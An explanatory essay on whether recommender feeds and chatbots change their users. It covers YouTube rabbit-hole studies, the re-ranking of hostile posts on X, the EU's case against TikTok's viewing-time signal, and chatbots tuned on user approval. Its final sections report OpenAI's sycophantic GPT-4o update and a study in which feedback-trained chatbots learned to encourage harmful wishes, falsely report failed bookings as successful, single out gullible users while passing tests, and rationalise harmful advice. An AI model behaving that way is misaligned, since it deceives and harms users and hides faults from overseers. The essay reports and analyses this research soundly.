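In 2018, Zeynep Tufekci argued in the *New York Times* that YouTube kept recommending more extreme versions of whatever people watched, so that videos of Trump rallies led to white supremacist rants and videos about jogging led to ultramarathons. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, distinguish this kind of "rabbit hole" from a "filter bubble". Recommendations match the viewer's side in both, but in a rabbit hole they also become more extreme as she keeps watching. Whether the recommended videos change her opinions is a separate question.

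Much of the early research could not answer these questions. The *Systematic review* of studies on YouTube recommendations and problematic content notes that most did not consider personalisation. The studies often started from a chosen video and followed recommendations at random. This method shows which videos a viewer could reach, but not which ones viewers actually reach.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues tried to separate the recommender's influence from the viewer's. They selected 125 real viewing histories from a panel of Americans using desktop computers, including 93 from people who watched a lot of far-right content. For each history, four bots (programs that log in and watch videos automatically) watched the first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about each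 bot. One bot then watched the 60 videos the real person had watched next. Another always took the top recommendation in the sidebar beside the video, a third picked at random from that sidebar, and the last picked at random from the homepage.

On average, the bots that followed YouTube's recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real person watched, the opposite of what we would expect if YouTube were pushing people towards extremes. The difference was small for people who watched centrist news and large for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. It did not change noticeably over the 60 videos, so there was no sign of a gradual slide towards extremes.

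Hosseinmardi and colleagues also gave bots a far-right history and then had them watch what a moderate person had watched. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched 30 to 40 videos from the moderate history, but a few were still on the homepage after 90. The homepage took longer to change when the far-right history was longer. A viewer who loses interest in far-right videos can therefore change most of her recommendations by watching something else, although some far-right videos will still appear on her homepage.

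The method treats what the real person watched next on YouTube as her own preference, but earlier recommendations there may have helped form it. Since the bots start with that preference in their histories, the comparison can miss this earlier influence, just as a switch-off experiment can. The comparison also applies only to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its algorithm and claimed to have cut views of "borderline" and harmful content by 50 to 70 per cent. Bots have no opinions, so testing whether recommendations change people's opinions requires another method.

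Liu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with YouTube's real videos and recommendations. In three experiments, people started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each time from a list of four. For some participants, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for the others only two did. The average session lasted 23 minutes. Surveys about a week before the session and immediately after it measured opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

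The slanted lists raised the share of liberal videos that liberals watched by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives watched by 12. But they rarely affected opinions. Only two effects on policy attitudes were significant, both in the same experiment on the minimum wage. Conservatives became more conservative by 0.03, and moderates who had started with a conservative video did so by 0.05. A shift of 0.05 is equivalent to one person in five moving one step on every five-point question.

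The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so large immediate effects are unlikely. But the two treatments were fairly similar, because the recommendation lists differed by only one video in four. The choice of first video changed the opinions of moderates who then got slanted recommendations, which suggests that the videos could persuade people.

In a fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues tested the rabbit hole effect by showing 1,032 people a fixed sequence of videos on the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. They detected no difference between the two sequences' effects on opinions. The team also used transcripts to measure how extreme real YouTube recommendations were, and found that the recommendations following extreme videos were slightly more moderate. They cite a bot study by Haroon and co-authors that did find recommendations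 becoming more extreme, but only slightly.

There is therefore little evidence that YouTube now typically leads viewers down a rabbit hole. There is better evidence that its recommendations lean towards the viewer's side. However, researchers can no longer test YouTube as it was in 2018, and Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects from months of viewing or on a small group of susceptible people. The recommendations they tested also weren't personalised to each participant's history.

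### Moving only the hostile posts

A chronological feed differs from an algorithmic one in many ways at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one kind of post in X's For You feed. Their experiment had 1,256 participants and took place during the 2024 American election campaign. *Science* published it in 2025.

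A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, among them animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post that showed at least four of them counted as hostile, and such posts made up about a tenth of what people saw. After three days without changes, a browser extension moved the hostile posts far down some people's feeds for a week. In a parallel experiment, it inserted extra hostile posts into other people's feeds. Each experiment had its own control group.

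The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder. Both margins of error come close to zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because the two experiments had opposite effects, as predicted. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. In short surveys inside the feed, participants also reported less anger and sadness when they saw fewer hostile posts and more when they saw extra ones, by about 4 to 5 points out of 100. These differences were no longer significant in the survey after the experiment.

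The size of the change in exposure may explain why reducing hostile posts affected feelings about the other party when switching the whole algorithm did not. The extension cut people's exposure to hostile posts by 91 per cent. In the 2023 audit by Milli and colleagues, posts hostile to the other side were only about a quarter less common in the chronological feed than in the algorithmic one. If warmth rises in proportion to the hostility removed, and the two definitions of hostility are similar enough, switching to the chronological feed would add only about 0.6 degrees. Gauthier and colleagues could well have missed a change that small.

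### Why the experiments disagree

Gauthier and colleagues switched the algorithm on for one group and off for another, using the same platform, the same seven weeks and the same questions. Those shared conditions can't explain why only one switch changed people's views, so the explanation must be the direction of the switch or differences between the two groups.

Whether the algorithm is being switched on or off also can't be the whole explanation. Piccardi and colleagues removed hostile posts from the feeds of people who were already using X, and those people's feelings changed within a week, so long exposure evidently doesn't make all of its effects permanent. Removing content can have an effect if enough of it goes, but a chronological feed still contains whatever the followed accounts post.

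Length of exposure is a more likely reason for the YouTube result. Participants spent about 23 minutes on Liu and colleagues' site and had nobody to follow, while X users had seven weeks to build up a different list of accounts. Most people also have settled opinions about gun control, but they may have had weaker ones about the criminal investigations into Trump, which were in the news that summer. Party loyalty, which is harder to change than either, did not change on X. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain reconciles the results differently, suggesting that adjusting how much people see of each political side often has little effect, while targeting animosity has a measurable one.

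These explanations fit the results, but researchers proposed them after seeing most of the results. The evidence that switching on an algorithm changes political views still comes from one experiment on one platform, with 1,206 people in the key comparison. Repeating the experiment on Facebook or TikTok would help show whether X in 2023 was unusual.

### Engagement as the cause

There is now fairly good evidence that the feed on X can change some of what people think and whom they follow, though the changes are small. It is harder to show that optimising for engagement causes these changes, because the For You feed differs from the Following feed in more than its objective. It also includes posts from strangers and reflects whatever else the company decides to promote.

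Some of the evidence is consistent with the algorithm optimising for engagement. Posts in the For You feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, and people who switched to For You used X more. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that the algorithm promoted whatever was most engaging, which happened to be more conservative content at the time. This would make the shift in opinion a by-product of promoting engaging posts.

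The owner's preferences are another possible cause, and Gauthier and colleagues say their results may depend on them. To separate the effect of these preferences from that of optimising for engagement, researchers would need to know what a feed based on engagement alone would have contained. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* describes a way to estimate this. Bots on TikTok received a Republican-leaning mix of videos, and the researchers compared it with an estimate of the mix the bots would have received if recommendations had depended only on observable engagement. This method can only use the figures a platform displays, such as plays, likes and comments, while the real ranking also uses predictions about each user.

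If engagement is the cause, its effect does not always run in the same political direction. YouTube's recommender, which also learns from what people watch, offered far-right viewers videos that were more moderate than the ones they chose themselves.

The re-ranking experiment doesn't settle whether a platform would lose engagement by showing less hostility. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts in their 2024 version, and hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts. But The Decoder's article on the experiment, *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, reports that people shown less hostility spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. If The Decoder's account is right, a ranking that optimises engagement would tend to keep the hostile posts, whereas if the 2024 version is right, a company could remove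 them without losing much engagement.

None of these experiments shows that a system learned to change people because changed people click more, as some simulated recommenders did. A ranker optimising only for immediate engagement could have had the same effect without learning to change people. Randomly assigning users of one app to different ranking objectives could show whether the objective matters here, provided the rankings drew on the same posts. A direct test of overuse would require the same kind of random assignment.

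### Whether people would object to the change

The researchers did not measure whether these changes went against people's own goals, so this is the question with the least evidence. They found no detectable change in wellbeing, but someone can be content with a feed that has led her away from what she cares about. A more conservative view of Ukraine is also not a loss of agency in itself, since a person may have considered new arguments and changed her mind.

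The drop in news does suggest a conflict. The people whose views changed had earlier chosen the chronological feed, and 73 per cent of them used X for hard news. The algorithm cut posts from news organisations from 27 per cent of the feed to 11 per cent and showed more posts from activists and entertainers. That is a worse feed by the standards of people who came for news, unless they found the activists more informative. But these people also agreed to switch for a few dollars, so they can't have minded much.

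It also matters whether people know what is influencing them. In the re-ranking experiment, 74 per cent of participants said they had noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X. Someone who feels colder towards her opponents after such a week will probably blame them. Colburn's standard is that a person should be able to understand why she wants what she wants, and by that standard this lack of awareness is a reason for concern even though the change was small. Participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment knew which feed they were using, but not what it had been set up to show them.

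Researchers could examine this with a modest addition to the X experiment. Before assigning the feeds, they could ask people what they hoped to get from X. Seven weeks later, they could show each person their newly followed accounts and changed opinions, and ask whether they wanted to keep them. If many people dropped the accounts, that would suggest the feed had changed them in ways they did not want. If people kept them, For You might also have changed the standards they used to judge. To check this, the researchers could show the same list to people who had started with similar views but stayed on the chronological feed.

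## The European Union's case against TikTok's use of viewing time

Regulators can act before researchers know how much a feed changes its users. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission, which enforces EU law on the largest platforms, suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time to decide which videos to recommend. The Commission's provisional view is that TikTok's recommender system gives more weight to how long people watch a video than to whether they press "not interested".

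### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. These include TikTok, Wikipedia and Booking.com, according to Qubit's *Addiktív algoritmusa miatt indul uniós vizsgálat a TikTokkal szemben* (2024). *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes the two most relevant duties. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services, including any caused by the design of their recommender systems. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

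The Commission accuses TikTok of failing to assess and reduce a risk. Neither article prohibits the use of viewing time or any other signal, so TikTok could in principle keep using viewing time if it reduced the risk enough in some other way.

A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's case against a company but does not decide it. TikTok can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission also consults the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators. If the Commission still holds its view, it can adopt a non-compliance decision and impose a fine of up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover (IT-Online, *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm*, 2026). ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025 (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*,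 2026). On that figure, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion.

A case can also end with promises that the Commission makes legally binding. TikTok closed the part of its case about advertising transparency this way in December 2025. In a separate case, Meta promised to let users reach its tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

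The Commission opened the TikTok case in February 2024 and took almost two years to reach its first finding on the app's design. Dittmer wrote on 16 November 2026, in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, that TikTok still had to respond formally to the latest finding.

### The February finding on addictive design

The finding of 6 February 2026 covered infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's highly personalised recommender. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission argued that constantly rewarding users with new videos puts them into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive use and weaken their self-control. This mode resembles the impulsive process in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

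The Commission also said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. Frequent opening is ambiguous evidence, though, because people may open the app deliberately or out of habit.

TikTok offers tools for managing screen time, but the Commission considers them too easy to dismiss and says that parental controls take time and skill to set up. It suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender. Its view of the existing tools may be too harsh, because the time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment reduced use even though most people could postpone them. However, those people had chosen their own limits, and unrequested reminders may be less effective.

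### Watching a video and rejecting it

The November finding concerns the ranking itself. In *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026), an AFP report carried by Khaleej Times, a senior EU official contrasted this finding with the February one on features such as notifications, and admitted that the EU was targeting TikTok's engagement-based business model.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a loop in which the more someone interacts with one type of video, the more of that type TikTok recommends. The Commission says this can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The longer press release, which advertising.gr published in Greek, gives the example of a user who repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss. The system treats this as interest and recommends more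 of them. But people may watch such a video because it worries them, in which case the system is wrong to treat their viewing as interest.

The Commission's second complaint is that a user who notices the mistake and presses "not interested" may see no change in her feed, because viewing time takes priority over her request to see less.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a ranking program scores videos by two predictions only:

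score = 0.05 × expected seconds watched − w × P(user presses "not interested")

Ines usually watches weight-loss videos for 40 seconds, although she has pressed "not interested" on several of them. The model predicts a 10% chance that she will press it on the next one. It predicts that she will watch a dumpling lesson for 15 seconds, with a 1% chance that she will press "not interested".

| Video | Score if w is 8 | Score if w is 20 | Score if w is 8 and viewing time does not count |
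|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-loss video | 1.20 | 0.00 | −0.80 |
| Dumpling lesson | 0.67 | 0.55 | −0.08 |

With w at 8, the weight-loss video comes first despite Ines's objections. The dumpling lesson overtakes it if the designers raise w above about 13.9 or remove viewing time. Either change would help Ines, but giving the button more weight does little for someone who watches the same videos and never presses it. Removing viewing time changes that person's feed too. If people in low spirits rarely object to what they are watching, this is a strong argument for removing viewing time, even though it is the more drastic remedy.

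According to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*, the Commission suggests both changes, along with easier-to-find controls and regular testing of the algorithm. These measures would still leave part of the loop in place. The loop the Commission describes includes liking videos as well as watching them, so a user who presses "like" on sad videos would probably keep getting them.

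The YouTube studies found little or no tendency for recommendations to become more extreme. This is weak evidence against the Commission's case, because the Commission uses "rabbit hole" to mean repetition. BetaNews' *TikTok under investigation for failing to protect minors* (2024) reported that the Commission also mentioned effects on radicalisation when it opened the investigation, but the November press release is mainly about mental health and body image.

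This focus limits how much the case can protect people's agency. Someone who keeps getting football videos after rejecting them has as little control over her feed as Ines, but a regulator would struggle to describe those videos as a risk to her mental health.

### What each side has published

The Commission says it relied on TikTok's risk reports, internal data and documents, TikTok's answers to its questions, a review of the research, and interviews with experts on recommender systems, psychology and psychiatry. The press release gives no figure for how much viewing time counts relative to the button, or for how many people get long runs of similar videos. The February findings were still unpublished on 2 March, when Verfassungsblog (2026) reported that the Commission still had to redact them. The Commission has seen documents that outsiders have not, so its claim about viewing time may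 well be right, but outsiders cannot yet check it.

TikTok rejects both findings. In February, a spokesperson told Stokel-Walker that they were "categorically false and entirely meritless". In November, the company said the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see, according to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*. In that reply, TikTok did not specify which statements were wrong or how much the "not interested" button changes a feed. It could answer the central charge by publishing the share of similar videos in people's feeds before and after they press the button.

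TikTok's risk report for 2025 supports part of the Commission's account. According to Isola, TikTok accepts in the report that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm their wellbeing even when every video follows TikTok's rules. TikTok calls such material "Concentrated Content" and rates the risk of harm from it, together with several other risks, as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

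Isola argues that the evidence for the lower rating measures the wrong thing. TikTok's main safeguard is a set of models that break up runs of similar videos, but the report doesn't say how much repetition they allow. It supports the rating with figures on videos that TikTok removed for breaking its rules on self-harm, suicide and dangerous challenges. The models deal with videos that break no rules, so the number of removals can't show whether someone still gets one video after another on the same theme. The report also counts how many people use the tools that users control, but doesn't measure what effect the tools have.

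Some of the outside evidence comes from Amnesty International, which employs Dittmer as a researcher and campaigns for changes to TikTok. Dittmer reports that in some of its tests, a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. The tests show that the feed can behave as the Commission says, but not how often it does so for real teenagers, who also watch other things. They also can't separate the effect of the videos on people's mood from the tendency of unhappy people to seek them out.

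Critics also object to the word "addictive". In a statement on the Digital Fairness Act, another EU law the Commission proposed in November 2026, the think tank ITIF (2026) pointed out that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder. It said there was no clinical evidence that the features in question cause addiction, and asked whether books and television would count as addictive too. Tech Policy Press' *How have platforms addressed addictive design under the DSA* agrees that the term lacks a precise definition.

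The objection to the word is fair, but the case against TikTok doesn't depend on a diagnosis. The Digital Services Act covers risks to wellbeing, and people can have a measurable problem with self-control without being ill. The comparison with books is a stronger objection, because the amount of time someone spends on something doesn't show whether they regret spending it.

*Addictive online design* (2026), a review by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers the business model behind addictive design, the psychology of common features and what researchers know about how well different policy measures work. It also covers gaps in that knowledge and points of debate. The review appeared on 11 November, five days after the Commission named its remedies for TikTok's feed and nine months after it named those for infinite scroll.

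### What a feed would lose without viewing time

TikTok records how long each person watches every video it shows them, while most people press a button on only a few. Dittmer writes that the company takes pride in tailoring a feed to a new user within minutes. Without viewing time, this would probably take much longer, and people who never press anything might see whatever is generally popular.

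Viewing time also records what users reject. Swiping past a TikTok video after a second is the quickest way to reject it, and easier than finding "not interested" in a menu. If the recommender ignored viewing time altogether, that swipe would not affect what came next, and users would lose the control they use most often. Some people would also lose recommendations they value but would not want to ask for. For example, a recently widowed man might watch videos about grief to the end but never like one.

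The remaining signals would have faults too. YouTube adopted watch time partly because ranking by clicks had rewarded misleading titles. If TikTok compensated by giving more weight to comments, it could promote quarrels, as X may have done by giving so much weight to replies.

The Commission asks TikTok to disable viewing time "as an indicator to recommend content", and this wording may leave room for a compromise. TikTok could count an early swipe as a reason to show fewer such videos, but stop counting a long viewing as a reason to show more. People could then still reject videos without effort, and a video they found hard to look away from would no longer bring them others like it. This would work less well for people like the widower, who did want more of the videos he watched for a long time.

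Neither the Commission nor TikTok has publicly estimated these losses. TikTok could measure them by removing viewing time from the ranking for a random group of users and comparing how often similar videos follow one another, how often people press "not interested", and whether they say they found what they came for. Tests of other ranking signals on other platforms can give only a rough idea of the losses on TikTok.

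### Meta, Los Angeles and Australia

In July 2026, the Commission told Meta to change the design of Facebook and Instagram, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). That case resembles the February finding against TikTok more than the November one. AFP's report of 6 November, published in the Khaleej Times, mentions the demand but no final decision.

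In the United States, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design in March 2026, according to *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026). The companies had been accused of building "addiction machines". Damages compensate for harm already done, whereas the Digital Services Act requires platforms to reduce risks in advance. A verdict can also be appealed, and doesn't in itself oblige a company to redesign its feed. A settlement can include changes to the product. In September 2026, TikTok avoided a trial in Alabama by agreeing to pay at least $100 million and to introduce time limits and other restrictions for teenagers.

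Australia's government proposes to let people opt out of social media algorithms and see a feed of updates from friends, family and pages they follow. The Straits Times' *The algorithms powering our social feeds* describes the plan, which would also make companies responsible for protecting under-18s from harmful content.

| Case or proposal | What it treats as the wrong | Main remedy | Latest stage reported |
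|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, February | The design: endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications | Breaks and less scrolling | Preliminary finding, no final decision by mid-November 2026 |
| TikTok, November | The signal: viewing time outweighs explicit choices | Explicit preferences in place of viewing time | Preliminary finding, TikTok yet to reply by mid-November 2026 |
| Meta, July | The design of Facebook and Instagram | Redesign | Commission's demand of July 2026 |
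| Los Angeles | The design, as a cause of harm | Damages | Jury verdict of March 2026 |
| Australia | The lack of choice | A right to opt out | Proposed legislation |

An opt-out lets people who like their feed keep it, and the government does not have to decide which signals are legitimate. The Digital Services Act already has a similar rule, which requires very large platforms to offer a version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user. But few people may use an opt-out. Lisa Harrison, a lecturer at Flinders University quoted by The Straits Times, cites a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people in six countries, in which only one in five said they would turn personalised recommendations off. She expects people who do to find their feed quieter.

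The low figure may mean that most people value personalisation, or that they would miss it in the moment whatever they thought of it on reflection. Those who switch will still see posts from any accounts the algorithm led them to follow, as the experiment on X showed. The choice is also all or nothing, so if Ines enjoys her personalised feed and wants only the weight-loss videos to stop, she would have to give up the whole feed.

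## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

TikTok can only recommend videos that somebody has uploaded, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer for each person and can praise that person's own plans. Developers can tune a chatbot on users' reactions much as a platform tunes a feed, but the chatbot has far more ways to get a good reaction.

### How ratings change a model

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train the model first on a vast amount of text, then on examples of good answers, and then with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method also used for several of the simulated recommenders. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, explains this third stage in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model writes responses to a prompt. Developers rate these using reward signals, then update the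 model to make the higher-rated ones more likely. Over many prompts, this changes how the model answers in general.

People cannot rate every response a model writes during training, so developers usually train a second model to predict their ratings. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A standard formula turns their choices into rewards, r(A) and r(B):

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

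If raters prefer answer A to answer B 73 per cent of the time, A's reward is 1 higher than B's. The reward reflects how often raters preferred A but not why, so A gets the same reward whether they picked it for being flattering or for being accurate.

Developers have mostly relied on paid raters to judge chatbots' answers to other people's questions. Users judge answers about their own jobs, illnesses and ideas, so they know better than a paid rater what they were trying to do. But they also have more reason to prefer a pleasing answer, and they usually rate it before acting on the advice. A model normally has no information about a paid rater, so training can only teach it what pleases raters in general, whereas a user's conversation contains a lot of information about that user.

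Users' approval also differs from how much they use a chatbot. Ines may give a dal recipe a thumbs-up and close the app, or argue with the chatbot for an hour without approving of any of its answers. A company can train a model on approval and then choose between finished versions by how often people return. OpenAI seems to have done both in the spring of 2025.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

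OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April and finished the next day. GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and about 500 million people used the chatbot each week. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a *New York Times* investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

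Sycophancy is researchers' term for a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had made the chatbot not only flatter users but also fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

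OpenAI published two explanations within a week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of training. In the second, it disclosed that the update had added a reward signal based on those ratings. The update also made other changes, including to the chatbot's memory and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

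An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose Ines asks whether she should leave her job to sell dal from a van. In training, the model writes a candid answer, which points out that she has no savings, and a flattering one, which calls the idea inspired. The primary signal rates the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. Users give a thumbs-up to 50 per cent of candid answers like this and 90 per cent of flattering ones. If s is the share of the reward that comes from thumbs ratings, then:

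reward = (1 − s) × primary rating + s × P(thumbs-up)

| Share s | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The flattering answer ranks above the candid one when s reaches about 0.43. If two changes each raised s by 0.25, engineers who tested them separately would still find the candid answer ranked first, but releasing both would raise s by 0.5 and put the flattering answer first.

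OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and has not published a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its staff concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. But the new signal is unlikely to be the whole cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the last couple of updates too sycophantic, he was also referring to the version from late March that OpenAI restored.

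A *Wall Street Journal* article, excerpted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reports that OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on such data barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. If the *Journal* is right, the April update increased an existing pressure to please users.

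Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI says the ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A developer could perhaps use only the thumbs-down ratings, but people also give them to correct answers they dislike.

### Why the tests did not stop the release

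Before a release, OpenAI runs the model on collections of test prompts, asks experts to talk to it, and gives it to a small group of users. None of the test collections used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some experts said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it.

OpenAI wrote afterwards that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. Both accounts could be true if the team never raised it as a formal test result, but the company would still have had a clearer warning than its explanation suggests.

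A deeper fault in the user trial was that OpenAI judged the new version partly by thumbs ratings, after training it partly on thumbs ratings. If training had made the model better at pleasing people without making it more useful, the trial would still have shown an improvement. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest counting how many people open an app as a check on whether longer sessions benefit them. According to four employees, people with the new version were more likely to come back each day, so that check would have favoured the sycophantic version.

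It is less clear why people complained within two days of the release when the trial users had been satisfied. One possible reason is that people enjoyed the compliments until they saw from posted screenshots that everyone else was getting them too. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users. Many others may have gone on liking the flattery, so we can't infer from the backlash how most people would have judged the update on reflection.

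OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give more weight to its experts' impressions, and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to offer a choice of personalities. These measures mostly affect how the company checks a finished model. OpenAI did not promise in either explanation to stop training on users' ratings, although in the first it said it would revise how it used feedback and give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

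Measuring satisfaction over a longer period should penalise advice that people later regret. But as Carroll and colleagues showed for recommenders, it can also reward a system for changing what satisfies people.

### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

Language models were sycophantic before April 2025, and researchers still do not know how much of this comes from training on feedback and how much from the models' initial training text. OpenAI changed too many things at once to separate the two causes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, isolated the effect of feedback by training models on ratings from simulated users.

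The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to avoid harmful answers. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and another language model estimated how each user would rate the conversation. The researchers then retrained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They chose a training method that uses separate good and bad examples because real users mostly rate one answer at a time. The conversations started from 128,000 different prompts in four settings.

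| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket | No mention of an error | Claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after taking the risk | Leave out the drawbacks |
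| Political questions | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

Before this training, the chatbot rarely gave harmful answers, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, developed it too.

In the booking setting, the user could not see that the booking had failed. A real traveller would eventually find out, but by then her thumbs-up would already be in the training data. Anyone who rates an answer before learning its consequences can reward a false one, even if they aren't gullible.

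Not everyone wants a therapist to encourage a harmful wish, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two groups of users. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority, typically with backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when the minority were only 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else sound advice. The result also held in a version that did not describe these users as gullible.

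Arithmetic helps to explain this. Suppose 98 per cent of users approve only of sound advice and the other 2 per cent only of encouragement. Giving each group what it prefers would please everyone, so training for approval rewards a chatbot for telling the groups apart. Average approval would be only two points higher than if everyone got sound advice, and a developer could easily take that for an ordinary improvement.

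### How the safeguards performed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing examples of safe behaviour into every round of training. These examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. But they improved the chatbot's scores on public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

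The second safeguard used another language model to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot could train on them. This often helped, though none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot became more likely to discourage people from booking, which is harder to recognise as a fault. In therapy conversations, the filter caught much of the open encouragement of harm, but the chatbot still learned some harmful behaviour from borderline examples that got through.

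Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little difference between the trained chatbots and the original model. For the chatbot trained with a 2 per cent minority, the difference disappeared. These tests use general questions, so they may never include the kind of user with whom the chatbot behaves badly.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer. A developer who took these explanations at face value would be misled about why the chatbot gave that advice.

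### How far the result applies to real products

All the users in these experiments were simulated. The same small language model served as the chatbot and most of the users, so the chatbot may partly have learned what gets high ratings from that model. In the setting about risky actions, users who took the risk always had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. The chatbot was also trained mainly to get high ratings from users, while ChatGPT's training combines user ratings with signals for correctness, safety and other qualities.

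The argument about targeting requires only that a few users reward harmful answers. In 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 per cent showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to it, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Both shares are far below 2 per cent, and it is not known how these people rate answers. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect weakened in smaller minorities, but their simulation produced a rating for every conversation. Real users rate few answers, so the signal from such a small share of them might be too faint for training to pick up, although 0.15 per cent of a billion users is still 1.5 million people.

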